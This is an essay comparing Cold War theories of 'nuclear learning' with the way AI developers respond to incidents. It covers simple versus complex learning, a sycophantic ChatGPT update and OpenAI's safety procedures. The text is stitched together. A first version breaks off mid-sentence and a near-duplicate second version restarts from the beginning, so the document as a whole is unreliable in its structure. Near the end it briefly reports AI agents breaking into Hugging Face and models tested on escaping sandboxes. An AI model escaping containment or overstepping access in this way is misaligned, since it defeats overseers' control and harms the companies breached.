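# Do AI developers change their beliefs about risk after incidents, or only their tactics?

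## What is the difference between changing a belief and changing a tactic?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) product fails in public, the company that built it usually apologises, repairs the product and announces procedures to prevent a repeat. These steps don't show whether anyone at the company now sees the danger differently. People who change their conduct after a mistake may have revised their beliefs, or they may only have found a safer way to pursue the same aims. Political scientists faced this problem long before chatbots existed, when they tried to work out whether the United States and the Soviet Union had learned anything from living with nuclear weapons or had merely grown more careful. Observers of AI developers can borrow the terms they developed.

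In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update that had made the chatbot flatter its users and promised better checks on future releases. A company would respond this way if it had come to fear such failures more, which is a change of belief, but also if it only wanted to avoid further embarrassment, which is a change of tactic. In this report, an "incident" is a failure of an AI system, outside the limits its developer intended, that harmed or alarmed people and drew a response from the developer.

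### The ends-means chain

*Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (Nye, 1987), where most later writers on the subject start, separates simple learning from complex learning. The distinction depends on an ends-means chain, which links an actor's goals to its strategy and then to its particular actions. For example, a government that wants its country to survive and keep its influence tries to deter attack, so it keeps missiles and has to decide where to put them. Simple learning happens when new information leads the actor to swap one means for another without changing its goals. Complex learning happens when the actor sees that its goals conflict, or that its chosen means defeats the goal it was supposed to serve, and sets new priorities as a result.

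Khan and Jacobs (2014), in *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia*, found scholars of India and Pakistan using "adaptation" for a change in means that leaves the overarching goals the same. "Tactical adaptation" has the same meaning here.

Nye's notes include an example of simple learning. The US Air Force had doubts about keeping rail-mobile missiles in garrisons, but decided the arrangement might be safe enough after watching the Soviets base their new SS-24 missile that way. Simple learning can therefore change a belief, in this case about how safe a basing method was. It still counts as simple because the change stopped near the bottom of the chain, and the Air Force didn't have to ask what the missiles were for.

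To find complex learning, one has to look at a government's goals. Nye's later essay *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011) described the superpowers as playing two games at once. Both sides won the first by avoiding nuclear war, while in the second, political competition, one side's gain was the other's loss. The two games conflicted because a weapon that could never be used would deter no one, so each government had to preserve some prospect of using its weapons in order to compete. A government that had put competition first and then came to put avoiding war first would have learned in the complex sense, even if it kept every missile it owned. Nye writes that learning occurs internationally when "new knowledge gradually redefines the content of national interests" and new policies follow. By his account, this took the two countries decades.

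They did not learn evenly, either. In 1987 he found different degrees of learning in five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, the problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the structure of the deterrent forces. So "did they learn?" is usually too coarse a question, because the same government can fundamentally rethink one danger while making only minor changes to how it handles another.

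A weakness of the chain is that nearly every link is an end for the link below it and a means for the link above. Deterrence is the whole purpose of a missile planner's job, but a president treats it as one way of staying alive. For an AI company, releasing products quickly is a means to revenue, revenue pays for research, and research is a means to whatever the company takes its mission to be. If the company slows its releases, the chain alone doesn't show whether it has changed an end or a means. It is more useful to ask about priorities, which become visible when two things the company wants conflict. If it used to choose speed over caution and now chooses caution, something high in the chain has changed, whether one calls that link an end or a means.

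### When a new procedure counts as learning

Jack Levy, a political scientist at Rutgers, reviewed the literature seven years after Nye's article and called it a minefield. In *Learning and foreign policy*, Levy (1994) treated a change of beliefs as central to learning and required that the change occur "as a result of the observation and interpretation of experience" (quoted in Khan and Jacobs). By this standard, an actor that changes course only because its circumstances have changed has not learned anything. Levy called this structural adjustment. For example, a country that stops threatening its neighbour because the neighbour has bought better weapons may hold the same beliefs as before.

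But the definition is also broad. For organisations, Levy treats learning as people's deliberate effort to improve the organisation's routines, which include its rules, procedures, strategies and technologies, as well as the culture through which members interpret them. A company that responds to an incident by writing a better release procedure has therefore learned by Levy's standard, but by Nye's it has learned only in the simple sense unless the goals behind the procedure also changed. Many arguments over whether a company "learned its lesson" probably arise because one side correctly points to the new procedure and the other correctly points to the unchanged goals.

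Levy gives a larger-scale example of extensive learning, most of it in the lower half of the chain. He thought the Vietnam War had probably taught Americans more about how to conduct a war, and about the need for support at home, than about the conditions (if any) in which the United States should intervene.

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied organisations rather than states, had drawn much the same distinction in *Organizational Learning* (1978), and both Nye and Levy note the parallel. In what they called single-loop learning, an organisation detects and corrects an error while leaving its objectives alone. In double-loop learning, it questions the objectives. A thermostat that turns on the heating whenever the room drops below 18 degrees is an example of a single loop, which becomes a double loop if a householder asks whether the room needs heating at all. Ernst Haas, who studied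 international organisations, called the smaller change adaptation and kept the word "learning" for cases in which an organisation examines the reasoning and values behind its programmes. Haas might therefore not count as learning some changes that Levy would call organisational learning.

Haas also wanted notions such as intelligence and effectiveness kept out of the subject. Levy agreed at least that people learn false lessons, and that these change policy as surely as true ones. Saying that a developer changed its beliefs about a risk is therefore not praise, because the change might have been for the worse. For instance, after a failure that had no consequences, the developer might have concluded that such failures do not matter much.

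### Facts, and what people infer from them

Jeffrey Knopf, who wrote the concept paper for a conference on what India and Pakistan had learned since their 1998 nuclear tests, makes a different distinction, between factual and inferential learning. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) explains that factual learning is learning what the weapons physically do, while inferential learning is drawing conclusions from those facts about policy and strategy. People can draw different conclusions from the same facts. Some inferred from the destructive power of nuclear weapons that the world must abolish them. Others inferred that governments should build forces that give nobody a reason to strike first, and still others saw an advantage in having more weapons than the enemy.

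Soviet officers who knew about the same bomb disagreed in this way in print. According to Nye's notes, General Talenskii wrote in 1965 that no illusion was more dangerous than the idea of thermonuclear war as an instrument of politics. Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that giving up on victory in advance meant disarming morally.

Two sides can draw different lessons from the same event. India and Pakistan mobilised against each other in 2001 and 2002 and then stood down. Khan and Jacobs report that Indian officials concluded that a long mobilisation could force Pakistan to change its policy, while Pakistani officials concluded that their own mobilisation, backed by nuclear weapons, had deterred India. Each side came away more confident in its own methods. Khan and Jacobs call both lessons exaggerated and add that outside intervention may have ended the standoff, in which case neither side's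 method had worked. Similarly, an organisation that has just survived a failure knows that the episode ended and has a strong incentive to credit its own response.

Knopf draws a second distinction, close to Nye's, between learning that changes means and learning that re-evaluates ends. This distinction is independent of the first. Suppose a developer discovers that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice ten times more often than it had believed. From this new fact, the developer might infer that it needs a better filter for the chatbot, or that it has been releasing chatbots too fast for anyone to know what they do. Only the second inference would lead it to re-evaluate its ends.

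Psychology partly explains why people are much more likely to conclude that a tactic failed than that a belief was wrong. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who worked on foreign policy, held that policymakers rely on belief systems, which give them "ready answers to basic questions about the world" (quoted in Weil, 2011, *Back from the Brink*, an undergraduate honours thesis on the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev). Weil compares belief systems to the paradigms that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described. Scientists who meet an awkward result usually explain it in a way that saves the framework, and leaders whose policy is failing usually change the tactic and keep the core belief. They are not necessarily being dishonest, since someone who thinks a strategy is sound will naturally blame its failure on poor execution.

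Tetlock therefore objected to theories that treat learning as a response to reward and punishment and look for it in policy changes, because leaders interpret the same events differently depending on what they already believe. In his view, learning is a change in the belief system, and a policy change is at best evidence of one. Since nobody can observe a belief system, Weil treats beliefs as physicists treat quarks, which nobody has seen either, and assumes they exist when what we can observe makes no sense without them. This is reasonable, but it depends heavily on whether the observations really can't be explained without beliefs.

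### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. For thirteen days the two countries came closer to nuclear war than at any other time in the Cold War, and during the worst of it messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to get through. The following June the two governments agreed to install the hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow.

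The hotline is a very clear example of a change in means. Both governments already wanted to manage crises without blundering into war, and when they found their communications too slow for this, they set up a faster link. Neither had to change its view of the other or of what was worth risking a war over. Even a government determined to repeat its conduct of 1962 would have wanted the link.

Kennedy's speech at American University in Washington, ten days before the hotline agreement, looks different. He asked Americans to re-examine their own attitudes towards peace and the Soviet Union. He announced talks in Moscow on a nuclear test ban treaty and said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere again as long as other states did not. By August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty that ended their tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under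 water. Atmospheric tests had helped both sides develop weapons, and each gave them up for an interest it shared with its enemy. If the speech was sincere, the crisis had led Kennedy to give more weight to avoiding war and less to gaining an advantage.

A historian could accept all of these facts and see only prudence in them. The test ban was not a new idea. Knopf found that in the 1950s, protest in America and abroad had already pushed President Dwight Eisenhower's administration to make a halt to testing its top priority in any arms talks, although the idea had not appealed to Eisenhower himself. In 1963, Kennedy may have been taking up an existing proposal when the public was frightened enough to let him. The treaty also restricted both sides less than it seemed to, since it allowed them to keep testing underground, and they did.

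Kennedy was already cautious during the Cuban missile crisis. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later held that a few Soviet bombs had been enough to deter the United States despite its overwhelming superiority in numbers, as Nye recalls in his 2011 essay. If Bundy was right, the men around Kennedy feared nuclear war enough to be deterred before the crisis began. They may have come out of it with the same beliefs and a stronger wish not to go through it again.

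Even long-standing caution need not come from a belief about the danger. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Nye cites, suggested that American restraint in using nuclear weapons may have come more from moral scruples and concern for public relations than from fear of escalation. A company's safety policy may likewise be a poor guide to what the company fears.

Khrushchev's case is more puzzling because he had a reputation as a gambler. Weil went through his policy year by year from 1955 to 1963, sorting his bargaining into coercion and accommodation, and tested learning against rival explanations: the balance of nuclear forces, the quarrel with China and pressures within Soviet politics. He concluded that the Cuban missile crisis had been a formative event, the kind that makes leaders reconsider. He conceded that a turn from threats to concessions could reflect adaptation rather than learning,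 so he also searched memoirs and Soviet records for signs of what Khrushchev thought. But his own material includes an American participant's recollection that the Soviets had been quite accommodating over a test ban throughout the Berlin crisis, years before Cuba, while Khrushchev was making threats over Berlin. Soviet policy on a test ban had therefore perhaps changed less after Cuba than his policy on Berlin.

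The Cuban case stays ambiguous, then, and I would not trust anyone who... 

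## What is the difference between changing a belief and changing a tactic?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) product fails in public, the company that built it usually apologises, repairs the product, and announces procedures to prevent the failure from happening again. An observer can't tell from these steps alone whether anyone at the company now sees the danger differently. People who change their conduct after a mistake may have changed their beliefs, or they may only have found a safer way to do what they always meant to do. Political scientists faced this problem earlier, when they tried to work out whether the United States and the Soviet Union had learned anything from living with nuclear weapons or had only become more careful. The terms they developed can also be used to describe AI developers.

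In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update that had made the chatbot flatter its users, and promised better checks on future releases. A company might do this because it had come to fear such failures more, or only because it wanted to avoid further embarrassment. Here, "incident" means a failure in which an AI system goes outside the limits its developer intended, harms or alarms people, and draws a response from the developer.

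### The ends-means chain

Later writers on the subject mostly start from Joseph Nye's *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), which distinguishes simple learning from complex learning. The distinction rests on an ends-means chain, which connects an actor's goals to its strategy and then to its particular actions. For example, a government that wants its country to survive and keep its influence tries to deter attack, so it keeps missiles and has to decide where to put them. Simple learning happens when new information leads the actor to swap one means for another but keep its goals. Complex learning happens when the actor sees that its goals conflict, or that its chosen means defeats the goal it was meant to serve, and sets new priorities as a result.

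Khan and Jacobs (2014), in *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia*, found scholars of India and Pakistan using "adaptation" to mean a change of means with no change in the overarching goals. "Tactical adaptation" has the same meaning here.

Nye's notes give an example of simple learning. The US Air Force had doubts about keeping rail-mobile missiles in garrisons, but after watching the Soviets base their new SS-24 missile that way, it decided the arrangement might be safe enough. The officers changed a belief, because they now thought the basing method was safer than they had before. The learning was still simple because the new belief was near the bottom of the chain, and nobody in the Air Force had to reconsider what the missiles were for.

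Complex learning involves a change in higher-level goals. In a later essay, *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, Nye (2011) described the superpowers as playing two games at once. In one, both sides won by avoiding nuclear war. In the other, political competition, one side's gain was the other's loss. The two games conflicted because a weapon that nobody could ever use would not deter anyone, so each government had to keep some prospect of use alive in order to compete. A government that had put competition first and then came to put avoiding war first would have learned in the complex sense, even if it kept every missile it owned. Nye writes that learning occurs internationally when "new knowledge gradually redefines the content of national interests" and new policies follow. By his account, the two countries needed decades to do this.

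They also learned unevenly. In 1987 Nye examined five areas (the destructive power of the weapons, the problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the structure of the deterrent forces) and found different degrees of learning. Asking whether a government learned is therefore usually too broad, because the same government can change its basic beliefs about one danger and only adjust its tactics on another.

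Nearly every link in the chain is an end for the link below and a means for the link above. Deterrence is the whole purpose of a missile planner's job, but a president treats it as one way of staying alive. Similarly, an AI company releases products quickly to earn revenue, uses the revenue to pay for research, and does the research to pursue whatever it takes its mission to be. If it slows its releases, the chain alone can't show whether it has changed an end or a means. Asking about priorities is more useful, because an actor reveals them when two things it wants conflict. If the company used to put speed ahead of caution and now does the reverse, something high in the chain has changed, whether we call speed an end or a means.

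### When a new procedure counts as learning

In *Learning and foreign policy*, Jack Levy (1994) reviewed the literature and called it a conceptual minefield. He defined learning mainly as a change of beliefs, which had to come about "as a result of the observation and interpretation of experience" (quoted in Khan and Jacobs). Under this definition, an actor that changes course only because its circumstances have changed has not learned anything. Levy calls this structural adjustment. For example, a country that stops threatening its neighbour because the neighbour has bought better weapons may hold the same beliefs as before.

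But Levy's definition is also broad when applied to organisations. He treats learning as people's deliberate effort to improve the organisation's routines, which include rules, procedures, strategies and technologies, as well as the culture through which members interpret them. A company that writes a better release procedure after an incident has therefore learned by Levy's standard, but only in Nye's simple sense unless the goals behind the procedure also changed. Many arguments over whether a company "learned its lesson" probably arise because one side correctly points to the new procedure and the other to the unchanged goals.

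Levy offers a larger-scale example, in which much was learned but mostly in the lower half of the chain. He thought the Vietnam War had probably taught more about how to conduct a war, and about the need for support at home, than about the conditions (if any) in which the United States should intervene.

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied organisations rather than states, had drawn much the same distinction in *Organizational Learning* (1978), as Levy notes. In what they called single-loop learning, an organisation detects and corrects an error but leaves its objectives alone. In double-loop learning, it questions the objectives. A thermostat that turns on the heating whenever a room drops below 18 degrees is working in a single loop, while a householder who asks whether the room needs heating at all is questioning the objective. Ernst Haas, who studied international organisations,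 called the smaller change adaptation and kept the word "learning" for cases in which an organisation examines the reasoning and values behind its programmes. He might well refuse to call a new procedure learning, even where Argyris and Schön would call it single-loop learning.

Haas also wanted to keep notions such as intelligence and effectiveness out of the subject. Levy agreed at least that people learn false lessons, and that these can change policy too. A developer that changes its beliefs about a risk has therefore not necessarily improved them. For example, it might conclude from a failure that had no consequences that such failures do not matter much.

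### Facts, and what people infer from them

Jeffrey Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, draws another distinction, between factual and inferential learning. Factual learning is learning what nuclear weapons physically do, and inferential learning is drawing conclusions from those facts about policy and strategy. The same facts can lead to different conclusions. Some people inferred from the destructive power of nuclear weapons that the world must abolish them. Others inferred that governments should build forces that give nobody a reason to strike first, and still others saw an advantage in having more weapons than the enemy.

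Two Soviet officers disagreed in this way, even though both knew about the same bomb. In 1965, according to Nye's notes, General Talenskii concluded that no illusion was more dangerous than the idea of thermonuclear war as an instrument of politics. Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that giving up on victory in advance meant disarming morally.

Two sides can draw different lessons from the same event. India and Pakistan mobilised against each other in 2001 and 2002 and then stood down. Khan and Jacobs report that India concluded that a long mobilisation could force Pakistan to change its policy, while Pakistan concluded that its own mobilisation, backed by nuclear weapons, had deterred India. Each side left the crisis more confident in its own methods. Khan and Jacobs call both lessons exaggerated and raise the possibility that outside intervention, rather than either side's method, ended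 the standoff. An organisation that has just survived a failure is in a similar position, because it knows that the episode ended and has a strong motive to credit its own response.

Knopf draws a second distinction, between learning that changes means and learning that re-evaluates ends. It is close to Nye's distinction and independent of the first. Suppose a developer discovers that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice ten times more often than it had believed. The developer might infer from this new fact that the chatbot needs a better filter, or that the company has been releasing chatbots too fast for anyone to know what they do. Only the second inference involves re-evaluating the developer's ends.

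People often change a tactic but keep the belief behind it, partly for psychological reasons. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who worked on foreign policy, held that policymakers rely on belief systems, which give them "ready answers to basic questions about the world" (quoted in Weil, 2011). *Back from the Brink*, Weil's undergraduate honours thesis on the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, compares these belief systems to the paradigms that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described. Scientists who get an awkward result tend to explain it in a way that saves the framework, and leaders who see their policy failing may likewise change the tactic and keep the core belief. They are not necessarily being dishonest, because someone who thinks a strategy is sound will naturally blame its failure on poor execution.

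Tetlock therefore objected to theories that treat learning as a response to reward and punishment and look for it in policy changes. Leaders, he argued, read the same events differently depending on what they already believe. In his view, learning is a change in the belief system, and a policy change is at best evidence of one. Because nobody can observe a belief system, Weil treats beliefs as physicists treat quarks, which nobody has seen either, and assumes they exist when what we can see makes no sense without them. This is reasonable, but it depends heavily on what counts as "making no sense."

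### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. For thirteen days the two governments were, by most accounts, closer to nuclear war than at any other time in the Cold War, and messages between President John F. Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The following June the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, known as the hotline.

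The hotline is one of history's clearest examples of a change in tactics alone. Both governments already wanted to manage crises without blundering into war, found their communications too slow for that, and set up a faster link. Neither had to change its view of the other or of what was worth risking a war over. Even a government that intended to act just as it had in 1962 would have wanted the link.

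Kennedy's speech at American University in Washington, ten days before the hotline agreement, looks different. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes towards peace and the Soviet Union. He announced talks in Moscow on a treaty to ban nuclear tests and said the United States would hold no more tests in the atmosphere as long as other states held none. By August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty that ended their tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side gave up tests that helped it develop weapons, for the sake of an interest it shared with its enemy. If one takes Kennedy at his word, the crisis had led him to give avoiding war a higher priority than before and seeking advantage a lower one.

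A historian could accept all of these facts and see only prudence in them. The idea of a test ban predated Kennedy's presidency. Knopf found that protest in America and abroad had already pushed President Dwight Eisenhower's administration to give top priority to ending tests in arms talks, although the idea had no instinctive appeal for Eisenhower himself. Kennedy in 1963 may have been returning to an existing proposal at a time when a frightened public would let him. The treaty also demanded less than it appeared to, since it left both sides free to continue testing underground, which they did.

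Kennedy was already cautious during the crisis itself. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later held that a few Soviet bombs had been enough to deter the United States despite its overwhelming superiority in numbers, as Nye recalls in his 2011 essay. If Bundy was right, the men around Kennedy feared nuclear war enough to be cautious even before October 1962. They may have come out of the crisis with the same beliefs and a stronger wish not to go through it again.

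Even long-standing caution may not come from a belief about the danger. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Nye cites, suggested that American restraint in using nuclear weapons may have been due more to moral scruples and concern for public relations than to fear of escalation. A company's safety policy may likewise not reflect what the company fears.

The puzzle is sharper on the Soviet side because Khrushchev had a reputation as a gambler. Weil went through Khrushchev's policy year by year from 1955 to 1963, sorted his bargaining into coercion and accommodation, and tested learning against rival explanations: the nuclear balance, relations with China and Soviet domestic politics. He concluded that the crisis had been a formative event, of the kind that makes leaders reconsider. But he conceded that a turn from threats to concessions could reflect adaptation rather than learning, so he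 also searched memoirs and Soviet records for signs of what Khrushchev thought. According to one recollection he cites, the Soviets had been quite accommodating over a test ban throughout the Berlin crisis, while Khrushchev was making threats over Berlin, so there was perhaps less of a turn to explain on the test ban.

A clearer case of complex learning came a generation later. Stein (1994), in *Political learning by doing*, argues that neither the shifting balance of power nor the arrival of a younger generation is enough to explain Soviet foreign policy after 1985. On her account, Mikhail Gorbachev learned from failure, by trial and error, and came to understand the Soviet security problem differently, which is more than finding a better way to solve the same problem.

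The same period also provides an example of the opposite, a changed belief with no change of policy. According to one account that Levy reports, Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union shortly before Gorbachev, had already concluded that Soviet troops needed to leave Afghanistan but that he could not get away with withdrawing them. An observer who judged by his conduct would have said that he had learned nothing. Public statements are also an unreliable guide to belief. The political scientist Jack Snyder thought President Harry Truman invoked the lessons of Munich for effect, while Levy thought Truman was sincere.

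### What a developer believes about a risk

An AI developer's belief about risk is its view of how likely a failure is, how bad it would be, how well the developer's own tests would catch it, and how much speed or revenue is worth giving up to avoid it.

A developer can revise one part of its belief about risk without revising the others, and the third part, how well its tests catch faults, deserves more attention than it usually gets. Suppose a developer thinks that one new model in fifty has a serious fault and that its tests catch nine in ten of these faults. It should expect one model in five hundred to reach the public with a serious fault. Then an incident shows that the tests catch only half. The expected figure rises fivefold to one in a hundred, although the developer has not changed its mind about how often faults arise or how much harm they do.

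In Knopf's terms, the first three parts are mostly matters of fact, and the fourth is an inference from them. Here, "belief change" means that a developer revises what it thinks is true about a risk enough to reorder its priorities, so the fourth part has to change along with at least one of the others. If the invented developer buys better tests but keeps all its launch dates, it has better information and the same priorities. That is tactical adaptation, and it may be sensible. A change in the fourth part alone is not enough either. A developer that slows down because a regulator has threatened it with fines may not have changed its view of the danger to its users, and Levy would call this structural adjustment.

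A developer's actions are easier to see than its beliefs. Its responses to an incident fall into four grades, which the table illustrates with an imaginary company whose customer-service chatbot has begun to insult people.

| Grade of response | What the developer changes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity management | What it tells the public | The company apologises and calls the insults extremely rare. |
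| Product fix | The system that failed | It adds a filter that blocks the insults. |
| Process change | How it builds, tests or releases systems | It tests every new version for insults before release. |
| Revised priorities | What it will give up to avoid a failure | It delays its next chatbot by six months and loses a large contract, because it no longer trusts its tests. |

The four parts and the four grades are this reference's own, and another author might divide them differently, but they do correspond to the political scientists' older terms. Publicity management requires no learning. A product fix and a process change both fit what Nye called simple learning, though Levy would count the process change as organisational learning. Complex learning would lead a developer to revise its priorities, but the developer under threat of fines could do the same, so an outsider needs further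 signs, such as whether the change lasts once it becomes expensive.

A higher grade is not always a better response. If the imaginary company expected occasional insults, judged them a small harm, and was right about both, it has nothing to revise and the filter is the correct response. But the filter is a poor response if the insults got through because the company's tests also miss worse things.

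## Can ideas about superpowers be applied to companies?

Nye and the political scientists who followed him studied governments, and their terms may not fit AI companies. A sceptic could say that companies have no beliefs to change. AI developers also have a different kind of evidence from the nuclear strategists, and some of their leaders said years ago that AI could be catastrophic. Perhaps nobody needs to know what a developer believes if it now behaves better.

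### Who does the believing

Argyris and Schön recall in *Organizational learning II* that the idea of a learning organisation repelled some distinguished social scientists in the early 1970s. It sounded like mysticism to them, because they believed that only individuals can think or hold opinions. Geoffrey Vickers held that if the phrase meant anything, it meant learning by individuals who happened to work in an organisation. Argyris and Schön explain in *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?* that, on this view, anyone who claims an organisation learned something makes what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake. Ryle's own example was a visitor who has seen a university's colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is.

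Simon (1989), in *Bounded Rationality and Organizational Learning*, agreed with the critics that all learning takes place inside individual heads. An organisation can therefore learn only when its members learn or when it brings in people who know something new to it. In Simon's example, he learned enough over a single dinner to decide to hire a young political scientist named James March, and his university made the offer. Simon thought it important to specify who in an organisation has a piece of knowledge, because the people making a decision may not have the knowledge relevant to it. An engineer at an AI company may know that a safety test is unreliable while the executive who approves the release does not.

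March later came to emphasise routines instead. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, hold that organisations learn by turning inferences from past events into routines. These can outlast the people who wrote them, so newcomers can follow a lesson without knowing the history behind it. Simon also described how a communication pattern might survive a complete change of people. In his example, one group of five passes all its messages through a leader and another passes them round a circle. Once both groups have the habit, experimenters let everyone talk to everyone, then swap the members one at a time until the groups have exchanged all their people. Simon predicted that each group would keep its original pattern. He believed someone had run this experiment but couldn't find the reference.

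*The Link between Individual and Organizational Learning* takes the middle position that all organisations learn, but ultimately through their members. Argyris and Schön argue that a collection of people becomes an organisation when it can make collective decisions, authorise someone to act for everyone and say who belongs. One member can then investigate a failure on behalf of the rest. The findings become the organisation's own when they change how people there work and enter their records and programmes. Khan and Jacobs similarly argue that in states, standard operating procedures can turn one official's lesson into the institution's.

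The two camps would judge AI developers in similar ways, by looking at what the people in charge think and at the procedures that will bind their successors. The objection that companies have no beliefs applies equally to governments, yet historians still ask what Khrushchev thought.

Anyone who writes about a developer's beliefs needs to say whose beliefs they are. Nye points out that different parts of a complex institution learn different lessons at different speeds. He gives the example of General Curtis LeMay, who led the US Strategic Air Command. In 1957 LeMay told a civilian investigator, Robert Sprague, that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground. Sprague objected that this was not national policy, and LeMay replied that it was his policy. Anyone who wanted to know whether the United States would strike first would have had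 to ask LeMay as well as the president.

An AI laboratory has similar divisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous capabilities, a Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders recommends safeguards, the top leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A safety researcher who comes to fear a failure can therefore change a recommendation, but only the top leadership can approve it. Founders who run the company have that power. Product managers probably matter more than their rank suggests, because they make many small choices about features and deadlines that top leadership never sees. The board can challenge the executives but depends heavily on them for information.

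These groups are also likely to explain the same incident differently. Levitt and March report that leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or outside forces, while their internal opponents do the reverse. After a bad release, the founders might blame a careless team, and the safety staff might blame the founders for rushing it.

Outsiders sometimes can't even tell whether the people with the relevant knowledge still have their jobs. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case in which the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

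The objection is therefore no reason to give up the inquiry. Saying that OpenAI changed its mind about a risk means that the people who can approve or stop a release changed theirs, or that they wrote the change into a procedure that binds them.

### A war nobody had fought

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, so Cold War strategists had to reason from abstract models. In the early 1960s, a young Pentagon analyst named Alain Enthoven told a general during an argument over war plans, "I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." The strategists were often wrong. In 1979 Henry Kissinger predicted that American nuclear weakness would make the Soviet Union take exponentially greater risks, but by Nye's account the opposite happened.

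AI developers, by contrast, watch their products fail all the time. Nye's 2011 essay compares nuclear weapons with cyber security, which is much more like AI in this respect. Hackers, criminals and spies constantly attack computer networks, so defenders build up evidence about which attacks work and which responses stop them. A cyber attack can also do only a small amount of damage, whereas even the smallest nuclear explosion crosses a dramatic threshold.

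But Nye wrote that nobody had yet seen a cyber war, by which he meant hostile acts in cyberspace with effects comparable to major physical violence. Attackers had swamped websites in Estonia and Georgia with traffic, and the Stuxnet worm had sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. These episodes gave some hints about cyber war, but they did not test how two states would respond to each other's moves, how damage would spread between systems, or whether anyone could stop the escalation.

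Organisations can get better at routine work by repeating it. Levitt and March cite studies of aircraft factories, which found that the labour cost of each airframe fell as the factory built more of them, roughly following Cₙ = C₁n⁻ᵃ. Here C₁ is the cost of the first airframe, Cₙ is the cost of the nth, and a is a constant that measures how fast the factory learns. If a is 0.32, the cost falls by about a fifth every time the total number built doubles. An AI developer may improve similarly at things it does every week, such as spotting abusive requests or withdrawing a faulty update.

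Rare disasters offer no such practice. Levitt and March note that the sample is tiny and that disputes over blame and legal liability confuse what people infer from it. Suppose a developer has made thirty releases without a disaster. If each release had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the developer would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of avoiding one, so the record is good evidence that the risk is lower than that. But if the risk was one in a hundred, the chance of avoiding a disaster would have been about 74 per cent. The record is therefore very weak evidence against a one-in-a-hundred risk, which would still be far too high if the disaster were a large one.

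Constant success can also mislead. Levitt and March use the term "superstitious learning" for cases where people feel sure they have learned something but are wrong about what caused the outcome. When an organisation always succeeds, its people come to credit whatever routines they happened to follow. A developer that has repaired a hundred small failures and never had a catastrophe may conclude that its repairs prevent catastrophes.

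The technology may also change before people have worked out the lessons. The first nuclear strategists assumed that atomic bombs would be scarce. The hydrogen bomb overturned that assumption in the early 1950s. It also let a missile carry enormous destructive power, which cut the time for a response to less than an hour. Likewise, a developer whose experience comes from chatbots that only produce text may know little about agents, AI systems that use tools such as a browser to carry out tasks over many steps.

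The superpowers had small failures too, which weakens the contrast with nuclear weapons. According to Nye, false alarms and accidents taught both governments about controlling their weapons and about the danger of escalation. Both could learn a good deal without a war, but not how a war would go.

People can partly make up for missing experience by inventing it. Levitt and March describe organisations that imagine histories of events that might have happened. This gives them more to learn from, but the histories are only as accurate as the people who imagine them. Armies hold war games for the same reason. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a more realistic exercise, in which the company has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the closed environments where it trains new models.

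This objection is therefore partly right. Developers have had many chances to learn from ordinary failures, so they have less excuse than the strategists did for not learning. For catastrophic failures, they still depend on argument and simulation. Outsiders are worse off than developers because firms have a financial incentive not to disclose failures, as Nye observed of computer intrusions.

### Leaders who already expected the worst

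In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. If they already thought that AI might cause human extinction, a chatbot that flattered its users could hardly have made them more afraid. Observers who look for a change of belief after such an incident may therefore be looking for something that could not happen.

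The statement came seven years after Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that had begun posting racist messages, and about three months after its Bing chatbot alarmed people who tested it. It cannot show what anyone at Microsoft believed before either incident, so this argument is limited to later incidents, such as the failures of 2025 and 2026.

Even there, the statement covers only part of what a developer believes about a risk. It describes how bad a failure could be, but gives no probability and doesn't address how well the signatories' own tests work. The signatories also didn't promise to give anything up. An executive could sincerely think extinction is possible and still trust the company's own checks completely.

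Khrushchev had combined this kind of dread with confidence. He recalled that when he became First Secretary of the Communist Party in 1953 and learned the facts about nuclear power, he couldn't sleep for several days. Then he became convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons" and could sleep again, though he added that the country still had to be prepared. Nine years later he sent missiles to Cuba. He probably had little left to learn about how terrible a nuclear war would be, but the crisis could have taught him how easily a gamble might start one.

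OpenAI's account of its own recent conduct follows the same pattern. In July 2026 some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November OpenAI wrote that the incident showed why it should not rely only on sandboxing, which means confining a model to a closed environment. It said it now believed in training its most advanced models without live internet access, and that it monitored every internal deployment in which a model used tools. If this account is accurate, OpenAI lost confidence in a safeguard without anyone there needing to change their mind about the risk of extinction.

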